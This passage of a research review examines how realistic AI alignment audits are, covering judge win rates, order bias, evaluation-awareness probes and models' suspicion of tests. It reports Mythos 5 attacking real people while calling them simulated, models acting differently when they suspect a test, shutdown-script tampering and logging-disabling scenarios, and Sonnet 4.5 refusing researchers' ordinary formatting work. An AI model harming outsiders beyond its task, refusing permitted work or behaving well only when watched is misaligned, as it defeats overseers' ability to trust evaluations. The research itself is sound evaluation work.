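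Kissane and colleagues conclude that the task was the main obstacle to realism. The rewrite supports a narrower conclusion, because it kept the alert and the writable script but changed the work around them and how the alert arrived. Much of the original problem was therefore the story leading up to the danger, which a team could fix without removing the danger. The judge still recognised about four in five of the best audits as tests.

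To see how the judge treated danger in real transcripts, the researchers left out the audits and compared the real transcripts in the mixed set with one another. Sonnet 4.5 ranked the coding sessions as most realistic, the vulnerable users' chats next and the harmful chats last. If it had found them all equally realistic, each transcript would have won about half its comparisons.

The coding sessions differ from the chats in format and age as well as in danger, so their lead is hard to interpret. The gap between the two groups of chats is better evidence because both came from WildChat, though each group had only 10 conversations. Gemini 3 Pro was less inclined to treat harm as a sign of a test, so this bias varies between models. A team that relies on one judge could mistake that judge's bias for a flaw in its scenarios.

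Some of the harmful chats may, in a sense, have been tests, because some users who typed in a dangerous request may only have wanted to see what the model would do. A judge that labels such a chat a test gives the wrong label but may be right about the user's intent.

Harmful requests rarely make models mention a test unprompted. Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful chats and read their new replies and reasoning. Both models mentioned being tested in only about 1 percent of cases. In AISI's sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on raised the possibility in more than a third of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a long agent run gives a model many more chances to voice suspicion than a single reply does. Still, they don't support the idea that harmful content alone explains most of the suspicion models voice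 in audits.

### Real people mistaken for simulated ones

In July 2026, a model made the opposite error and treated something real as part of a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took the most serious actions and described the real people as simulated in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported the institute's investigation that November in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

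The investigators reconstructed the situation with simulated tools and no internet access. They used the summary that an agent writes of its earlier work when its context fills up, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and uninvolved. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the person. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, with about four additions, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope. When allowed to carry on, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16.

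This is a problem for any measure that relies on asking a model what it believes. Post-hoc questioning would have shown that Mythos 5 recognised a real person, but the answer did not predict what the model would do. The investigators found similar gaps between answers and behaviour in five of the six other models they compared, although in some the gap was smaller or absent when they asked whether the person was real instead of whether the attack would cause harm.

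Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the person was simulated were also poor. One of the most common was that the person's software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers now keep such files. Another was that dates in the environment fell in 2026, but the model itself came out in June 2026. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the person was not real. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. If so, a model's claim that a scene is artificial may be weak evidence about the scene, because the claim may depend more on what the model is trying to do.

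To see whether the behaviour was more widespread, the investigators ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave the model a cybersecurity challenge that it had supposedly failed to solve so far, and the auditor, Claude Opus 5, invented all the tool results. The models' reasoning contained several kinds of suspicion:

- Most models considered in a majority of runs whether the online services they reached were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated that the services were real more often than they stated that they were simulated, and many runs contained both statements.
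- GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and each of the others in less than 10 percent.
- Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that it might be in a test of alignment. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test 45 percent of the time.

In this setting, a model can reasonably doubt that the services are real, because real cybersecurity exercises often include copies of public websites. Doubt about the tool results is a better sign of a fault in the simulator, though the two kinds of doubt are sometimes hard to tell apart in the model's reasoning.

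*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute had tried to remove such faults. It gave the auditor small programs for things it tended to get wrong, such as the fingerprints computers calculate from a file's contents. It also instructed the auditor to notice when the target had spotted an error, then go back and correct it. On review, some of the errors Astra reported were genuine and others were not. In one case, Astra had miscounted a fingerprint.

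A model may act worse than it would towards real people if it thinks its victims are simulated, and better if it suspects an alignment test. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step of the attack in 60 percent of runs, and the later Opus 5.5 in none. But the later Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

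They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, because a model made the same claim while causing real harm in July. They also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 percent for how often models voiced such suspicions in the company's internal use. The July incident is less direct evidence about ordinary deployment, because the model was taking part in an evaluation and had good reason to expect parts of it to be simulated.

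### Does it matter if the task itself raises suspicion?

Souly and colleagues argue that if deployment contains the same tasks as the tests, the model will be just as suspicious of them there, so a test can still show how it would behave. But they also argue that many of the risks researchers study arise only in high-stakes work that people have probably not yet given to models. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect a test whenever it is given such work.

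The first argument can hold even when real cases are rare. Suppose a model sees a shutdown alert 1,000 times in tests and 10 times in real use. If nothing else distinguishes the two, it should be about 99 percent sure each time that it is in a test. Its suspicion would be wrong on the 10 real occasions, but it would have no basis for behaving differently on them, so the tests would predict its behaviour well.

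The prediction fails if the environment reveals the test. If directory listings are consistent in real use but not in the simulator, the model can pick out the 10 real alerts and behave differently on them. The first argument therefore depends on a realistic environment for the dangerous task itself, but AISI could check realism only for ordinary tasks.

The prediction can also go out of date. If companies later gave models far more responsibility and real alerts became as common as simulated ones, the probability that an alert was a test would fall to 50 percent. A model that behaved well only when it was at least 90 percent sure it was being tested would have passed every earlier test. It could then start to misbehave, even though neither the model nor the tests had changed.

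The evidence is mixed. AISI's researchers twice saw Sonnet 4.5 refuse to help with their own work, once when they asked it in a chat window to format text that described their scenarios. These refusals resembled those in the simulated research tasks, so in these cases sensitive content had a similar effect inside and outside the tests. However, Williams and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 voiced awareness of a test, that awareness appeared to affect its decisions more often in conventional alignment tests than in replayed real conversations. The tests and conversations differed in format as well as content, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

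The second argument seems stronger for the gravest risks, such as an agent with control over its own replacement, because there are almost no real cases. It is weaker for the routine disk-space case, because developers do ask agents to delete files, and the target may see no sign that the old directory is the last backup until it checks.

### Remedies and their costs

Telling the target that it is in deployment is easy but unconvincing. Baek and colleagues found that models assigned a probability of 15 to 55 percent to being evaluated even when the system prompt described a real deployment. With an empty system prompt, the probability was about the same or higher.

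A team can rewrite the story around the danger, as Kissane and colleagues did with the shutdown alert, but if it keeps revising to raise its score, the scenario may no longer test anything. After Ahlqvist and colleagues revised their audits using the target's criticism, at least two of GPT-5.5's audits contained only routine work up to the turn limit and never reached the situation they were supposed to test. Opus 4.8 often refused to comment on high-stakes messages, so the most dangerous parts of its audits probably received the least revision.

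Discarding the scenarios that judges recognise most easily would, like discarding those that people rate as unlikely, tend to remove the most dangerous ones.

A better approach is to match the real transcripts to the audits on harm and stakes, so that danger no longer reveals which transcripts are audits. The mixed set and Lim and Neo's inclusion of real sessions with misbehaviour were steps in this direction. For the disk-space case, the ideal reference would be real sessions in which an agent came close to deleting something irreplaceable, but few of those are public.

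Matching can also raise the score without any improvement in the audits. If an audit wins 10 percent of comparisons with ordinary sessions and 40 percent with harmful ones, replacing half of the ordinary sessions with harmful ones raises its win rate from 10 to 25 percent. Researchers should therefore report the win rate separately for each kind of real transcript, and show how the same judge scores the real harmful ones.

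Where no matched records exist, a team can run ordinary tasks through its simulator and report that score separately, as AISI did. This measures how realistic the environment is without dangerous content affecting the score, but a simulator that produces a convincing bug fix may still produce an unconvincing shutdown alert. Replaying real conversations means that most of the material doesn't have to be invented, but it covers only harms that have already come up in users' conversations with a model.

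A team could also estimate directly how much of its score depends on content. It could reduce every transcript to one plain sentence about the task, such as "a developer asks an agent to free disk space, and the only backup is at risk", and ask the judge to pick which sentence in each pair describes a test. If the judge did nearly as well as it had with the full transcripts, the original score would be weak evidence of how realistic the tools, the files or the user's messages were.

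## How far the measures agree

Two measures of realism can favor the same method of writing scenarios but differ on which individual scenarios are realistic. Suppose a team generates ten versions of the routine disk-space case from scratch and ten more with real tool definitions. A judge rates each transcript, and the team flags those with low ratings. A monitor searches the target's reasoning and flags any transcript in which the target mentions a test.

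| Transcripts | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the monitor | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 written from scratch | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 written with real tools | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Real tools halve the number of suspicious transcripts by either measure, but the judge and the monitor flag none of the same transcripts in that row. The overlap of six in the other row is no better than chance, because two lists of eight drawn at random from the same ten transcripts would share 6.4 on average. A team could therefore use either measure to choose between the two methods, but would get conflicting answers about which transcripts to rewrite.

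Statistical distance gives one number per set, so researchers can compare it with other measures only on whole sets. Ratings, classifiers and judges can score individual cases, which lets researchers compare them with each other case by case as well as on whole sets.

None of the studies behind these measures appears to have applied human ratings, a trained classifier, a statistical distance and a model judge to the same scenarios. The evidence comes from comparisons of two or three measures at a time, nearly all of which rely on language models. Direct comparisons of people and models on realism are scarce. The closest is the interim work from early 2025, in which a small team had both judge the same transcripts but treated the human ratings as the correct answers.

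### Agreement about methods

Kissane and colleagues compared three measures on their reward-hacking audits: the realism win rate, a rating from 0 to 10, and the share of transcripts in which the target mentioned being tested. Audits in which the auditor had real system prompts, tools and code did better on all three measures than both default Petri and Petri with a realism classifier.

The agreement among these three measures is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones would be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge for every measure, so all three could miss a flaw that it tends to overlook. The improvement was also large, and the measures might still disagree about smaller differences.

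The measures agreed less closely on individual audits. Because the ratings clustered around a few values, audits with the same rating could have quite different win rates. The judge also confidently rated some real sessions as tests, including some of the first author's coding sessions. Kissane and colleagues recommend using several measures.

Measures can also disagree about whether a method helps. In the coding audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the real agent harness raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 but did not reduce how often the model mentioned tests. A team that counted only those mentions would have concluded that the harness made no difference. The UK AI Security Institute's pairwise and post-hoc results differed on how much its simulator had improved on Petri. In customer-service simulations, the most human-sounding simulated user did not produce the most realistic outcomes.

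The win rate against real transcripts is sometimes too low to rank methods clearly. With GPT-5.5 as target and judge, neither default audits nor audits in the real harness won more than 3 percent of these comparisons. When Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the two kinds of audit directly, GPT-5.5 picked the harness version as more realistic 82 percent of the time. Across all five targets, the harness version won 62 to 82 percent of direct comparisons.

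The ranking of methods stays partly the same when the judge changes. Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. The harness and critique refinement each still beat default Petri, and using both still ranked first, but which of the two did better alone depended on the judge.

### Pairwise choices and single ratings

In *The realism win rate is fragile* (2026), Menon tested whether a judge's choices between pairs of transcripts match its ratings of single transcripts. The synthetic transcripts were ten Petri audits with Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor and Haiku 4.5 as the target. In five of them, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it, and the target could tamper with the shutdown script. In the other five, the target discovered that a system was logging its actions, and the target could disable that system.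 The auditor had instructions to write like a developer, make occasional typos and add ordinary noise, such as update notices, to the tool results. The real transcripts were ten technical conversations from WildChat.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each judged every pair in both orders, three times per order, which gave 300 verdicts per scenario. Both judges tended to favour the transcript they read second. Sonnet described one audit as reading "like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first and as "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

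Menon also had the judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 (definitely synthetic) to 10 (definitely real), and averaged three ratings. For both judges, no synthetic transcript had a higher average than any real one. If the judges always chose the transcript with the higher average, they would never choose a synthetic transcript over a real one.

| Judge | Extra wins for audits shown second | Win rate over both orders | Win rate predicted from ratings |
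|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 30–43 points | 28–45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7–9 points | 4.4–7% | 0% |

Menon recommends showing each pair in both orders. This prevents the order from favouring either side, but it still affects the win rate. If a judge picks whichever transcript comes second in 40 percent of pairs and correctly picks the real one in the rest, the audits win 40 percent of the time when shown second and never when shown first. Their overall win rate is then 20 percent, even though the judge never preferred an audit for its content.

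In general, the win rate includes at least half of the order effect. Sonnet's win rates are between 28 and 45 percent, and position therefore accounts for at least 15 to 21.5 percentage points of them. Opus's win rates are between 4.4 and 7 percent, and position accounts for at least 3.5 to 4.5 points.

Menon describes the gap between the win rates and the 0 percent prediction as inflated realism. But comparing averages gives all-or-nothing predictions. If an audit averages 4.9 and a real conversation averages 5.1, the comparison predicts that the real one always wins. A judge whose assessments vary from one reading to the next would sometimes choose the audit, so the audit's win rate would be above 0 percent even if the judge's underlying assessment was the same in both tasks.

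Such noise alone could explain the results for Opus if the judge's impressions of each transcript vary around a fixed average in a bell curve, it picks whichever transcript seems more real at the time, and all pairs are equally hard. For Opus to pick the audit 7 percent of the time, the gap between the two averages must be about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison. Averaging three ratings reduces that noise by a factor of √3, so the averaged ratings would be in the wrong order in only about 0.5 percent of pairs. With 50 pairs per scenario, the most likely number of such pairs is zero, which is what Menon found.

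It cannot explain the results for Sonnet. At a win rate of 28 percent, the averages should still favour the audit in about 8 of the 50 pairs (16 percent), and at a win rate of 45 percent, in about 21. They favoured it in none, so Sonnet's pairwise choices must have been noisier or more biased than its ratings, at least partly because Sonnet tended to choose the second transcript.

A fairer comparison would average both kinds of judgment. For example, researchers could count each pair once, by the majority of its six verdicts. A pair that the judge always decided by position would then count as a tie.

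The results also give reason not to treat the win rate as an upper limit on what a model can recognise. Sonnet's ratings separated the audits from the real conversations without error, but its pairwise verdicts were right only 55 to 72 percent of the time. Menon does not settle which task better reflects the awareness that matters during a test.

The ten audits and ten real conversations were probably easy to tell apart, because the audits were agent sessions that involved a shutdown or surveillance and the conversations were shorter technical chats. Both judges also came from the same company. Menon repeated the order test on audits in which the auditor had real prompts, tools and code, and Sonnet again favoured the transcript it read second. In a pilot of 50 comparisons, Opus never chose one of these audits, even when it came second, so the pilot could not reveal an order effect.

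### Activations and spoken suspicion

Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test with a probe on its activations or a judge that reads its replies. Heidari and colleagues compared the two methods in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the model, the researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences:

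*v* = average over the 16 pairs of [*a*(deployment prompt) − *a*(evaluation prompt)]

probe score of a prompt *x* = *a*(*x*) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *a* is the list of activations, and *v* is the direction in which they change when a prompt sounds more like deployment. A higher score means the model's activations for *x* lie further in that direction.

The probe was tested on separating real WildChat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark that pressures a model to say something it doesn't believe. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5, so its result was not a general property of the activations. But at several other layers, the probe's AUROC was below 0.5.

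To measure whether the models' replies showed awareness of being tested, Heidari and colleagues collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for a model that changed its answer because it thought it was being tested. The researchers then checked whether the prompts with the most test-like probe scores also produced the highest awareness scores. The absolute correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

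Random directions reached a higher correlation than the probe in four of the six models. The probe did better in Qwen3-32B (0.188 versus 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 versus 0.124). The random figure is the highest from ten attempts, so a useless probe would beat it about one time in eleven. It would do so in at least two of six models about one time in ten, so the two results are weak evidence of a real link.

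However, the correlation could not have been high, because at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies scored 0. If a share *p* of the replies scores above 0 and those scores are treated as equal, a probe that ranked all of those replies above the rest would still reach a rank correlation of only about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Model | Replies scored above 0 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
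| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.31 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07 |

The correlation of 0.188 for Qwen3-32B is therefore almost half the maximum. Only five of Nemotron's 3,000 replies scored above 0, so its correlation could not have come close to 0.19.

The comparison also used only MASK prompts, all of which are tests. If a model recognised every prompt as a test but mentioned this in only a few replies, at random, the correlation would be close to zero even though the probe and the judge were both right. Including replies to WildChat prompts would have shown whether the models mention tests mainly when they are being tested.

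When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the evaluation side of the probe's direction, the average awareness score rose by up to about 0.2 points for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested, even if ordinary differences along it predict little.

The averages also agreed better than the individual cases. Both Olmo models have earlier public versions from before and after supervised fine-tuning, the training stage in which a model learns from example answers. After this stage, the probe separated tests from real prompts better, and the models voiced suspicion more often. The share of replies scored above 0 rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent for the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 percent for the larger one.

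### One judge with two sets of instructions

The same judge can flag different replies when its instructions change. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rescore the replies from 0 to 100 under new instructions. The original instructions defined every score, counted only remarks tied to evaluation or observation, and required the lower score when in doubt. The new instructions defined only the ends of the scale and had no such rule.

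Under the strict instructions, about 163 of Qwen3-8B's 3,000 replies scored above 0, compared with about 93 under the loose ones. Both totals suggest that the model rarely voices suspicion, but only about 12 replies scored above 0 under both sets of instructions, and five would be expected by chance. The two sets of scores agreed on 92 percent of replies, almost entirely because most replies scored 0 under both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06, and it never exceeded 0.09 for any model or training stage.

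For Olmo3-7B, even the totals differed. Under the strict instructions, 3 percent of its replies scored above 0, compared with 58 percent under the loose ones. A team using the strict instructions would conclude that Qwen3-8B voices suspicion more often than Olmo3-7B, while a team using the loose ones would conclude that Olmo3-7B does so about 19 times as often as Qwen3-8B.

The researchers read 80 replies that had scored 0 under the strict instructions and at least 75 under the loose ones. Only four explicitly referred to evaluation. Most of the others discussed a role or an instruction. For example, a model playing a supermarket manager planned how to avoid mentioning the shop's finances. In these cases, the scores under the strict instructions were much closer to what the researchers wanted to measure.

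### Awareness judges against a human reader

Heidari and colleagues did not check their judge against human ratings, but Ahlqvist and colleagues checked theirs. Of their 352 transcripts, 72 were flagged by at least one judge. One of the researchers rated 65 of these from 1 to 10 and skipped the other seven because of the language they were in. Some judges scored only awareness in each call, while others scored all of Petri's dimensions at once.

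| Judge | Scored in each call | Rank correlation with the human ratings | Average difference from the human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Awareness only | 0.82 | −0.15 |
| Opus 5 | All dimensions | 0.76 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Awareness only | 0.70 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | All dimensions | 0.49 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | Awareness only | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | All dimensions | 0.16 | −2.80 |

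Newer judges matched the human ratings better, and all of them gave lower scores on average than the person did. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose to average the awareness-only scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This average correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings and had the smallest typical error, 1.45 points.

These correlations may be too high, because the human rater could see the judges' scores and explanations for each transcript, though not which judge had given them. Only one person rated the transcripts, so agreement between human raters is also unknown, and people often disagree about how real a transcript seems.

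The low correlation for GPT-5.4 also matters for the probe study, which used GPT-5.4 as its judge. If GPT-5.4's scores only loosely follow what a person would find in a reply, even an excellent probe would correlate weakly with them. The evidence is indirect, because the audits were long conversations while the MASK replies were short, and the two teams gave the judge different instructions.

A good match on awareness is also weak evidence about the realism win rate, which measures something else. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked their win rates against human judgments.

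### Where the disagreements come from

Some measures disagree because they assess different things. The ratings by Kissane and colleagues are about a transcript's purpose, while their pairwise question is about its origin. Real users sometimes test models too, which may explain some of the low ratings that real sessions received.

Some disagreements come from an unclear definition, which more data would not fix. Lim and Neo had a person check one of their judges, which looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked a question. The person and the judge disagreed on three of ten transcripts. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person did not count as a change. Stating that such edits count would probably have resolved all three disagreements.

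Changing the reference set can reverse the ranking of two methods. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created real coding sessions with Sonnet 4.6 as target and judge. Using the real harness raised the win rate when the judge compared each re-creation with the session it was based on, but lowered it when the judge compared each of the same transcripts with all 50 sessions. When the judge compared them directly with default re-creations, the harness brought no clear improvement.

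Noise also limits agreement, because a measure that gives different answers when repeated cannot match another measure closely. If reliability is the correlation between two runs of the same measure, then:

highest correlation to expect = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If repeated ratings correlate with each other at 0.6 and repeated win rates at 0.8, ratings and win rates would correlate at no more than about 0.69, even if they reflected the same opinion. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be fairly good. Researchers can estimate reliability by running each judge twice on the same transcripts.

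Noise is a bigger problem when events are rare. Lim and Neo searched 100 real sessions for voiced suspicion and flagged only one, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 percent. The similarly low rate in their audits is therefore weak evidence that audits and real sessions provoke equal suspicion.

A judge's biases can also affect some measures more than others. A preference for whichever transcript comes second changes the win rate but cannot affect a rating of a single transcript. Win rates also changed, especially with Opus 4.7, when Ahlqvist and colleagues varied whether the judge read the system prompt and tools before or after the conversation. The harness beat default Petri in their coding scenarios in either order.

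To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers need to change one thing at a time. The strict and loose instructions for GPT-5.4 differed in four ways, including the scale and the rule for uncertain cases, so Heidari and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. Menon's two tasks differed both in whether the judge saw one transcript or two and in how many judgments went into each result.

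### What a usable report should state

A realism score is hard to interpret or reproduce without details of how the researchers obtained it. A usable report should state:

- the exact question, the judge model, and whether the judge could read the target's reasoning
- where the real transcripts came from, how old they are, and how other real transcripts score against them
- the win rate for each order as well as the average
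- how often the judge repeats its own verdict, and how often another judge agrees
- how many cases each measure flagged and how many both flagged, as well as the percentage of agreement
- how many independent seed instructions or source sessions the audits came from

If researchers published scores for individual transcripts, others could check whether two measures pick out the same cases. Researchers can often publish these scores even when they cannot publish the transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, released the WildChat conversations they used but not the coding sessions, which people had donated for internal use only.

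For the routine disk-space case, a team might report that 40 audits from eight seed instructions won 24 percent of comparisons with 25 real sessions in which an agent deleted files. The audits won 33 percent when shown second and 15 percent when shown first. Other real sessions of the same kind won 46 percent against the same 25. With another judge, the audits won 11 percent. Six audits were on both judges' lists of the ten least realistic, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. The target mentioned a test in two of the 40 runs.

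The team could then start by rewriting the six audits on both lists. It would also know that its win rate depends heavily on the judge, and that the target's remarks are too rare to show which other audits need work.
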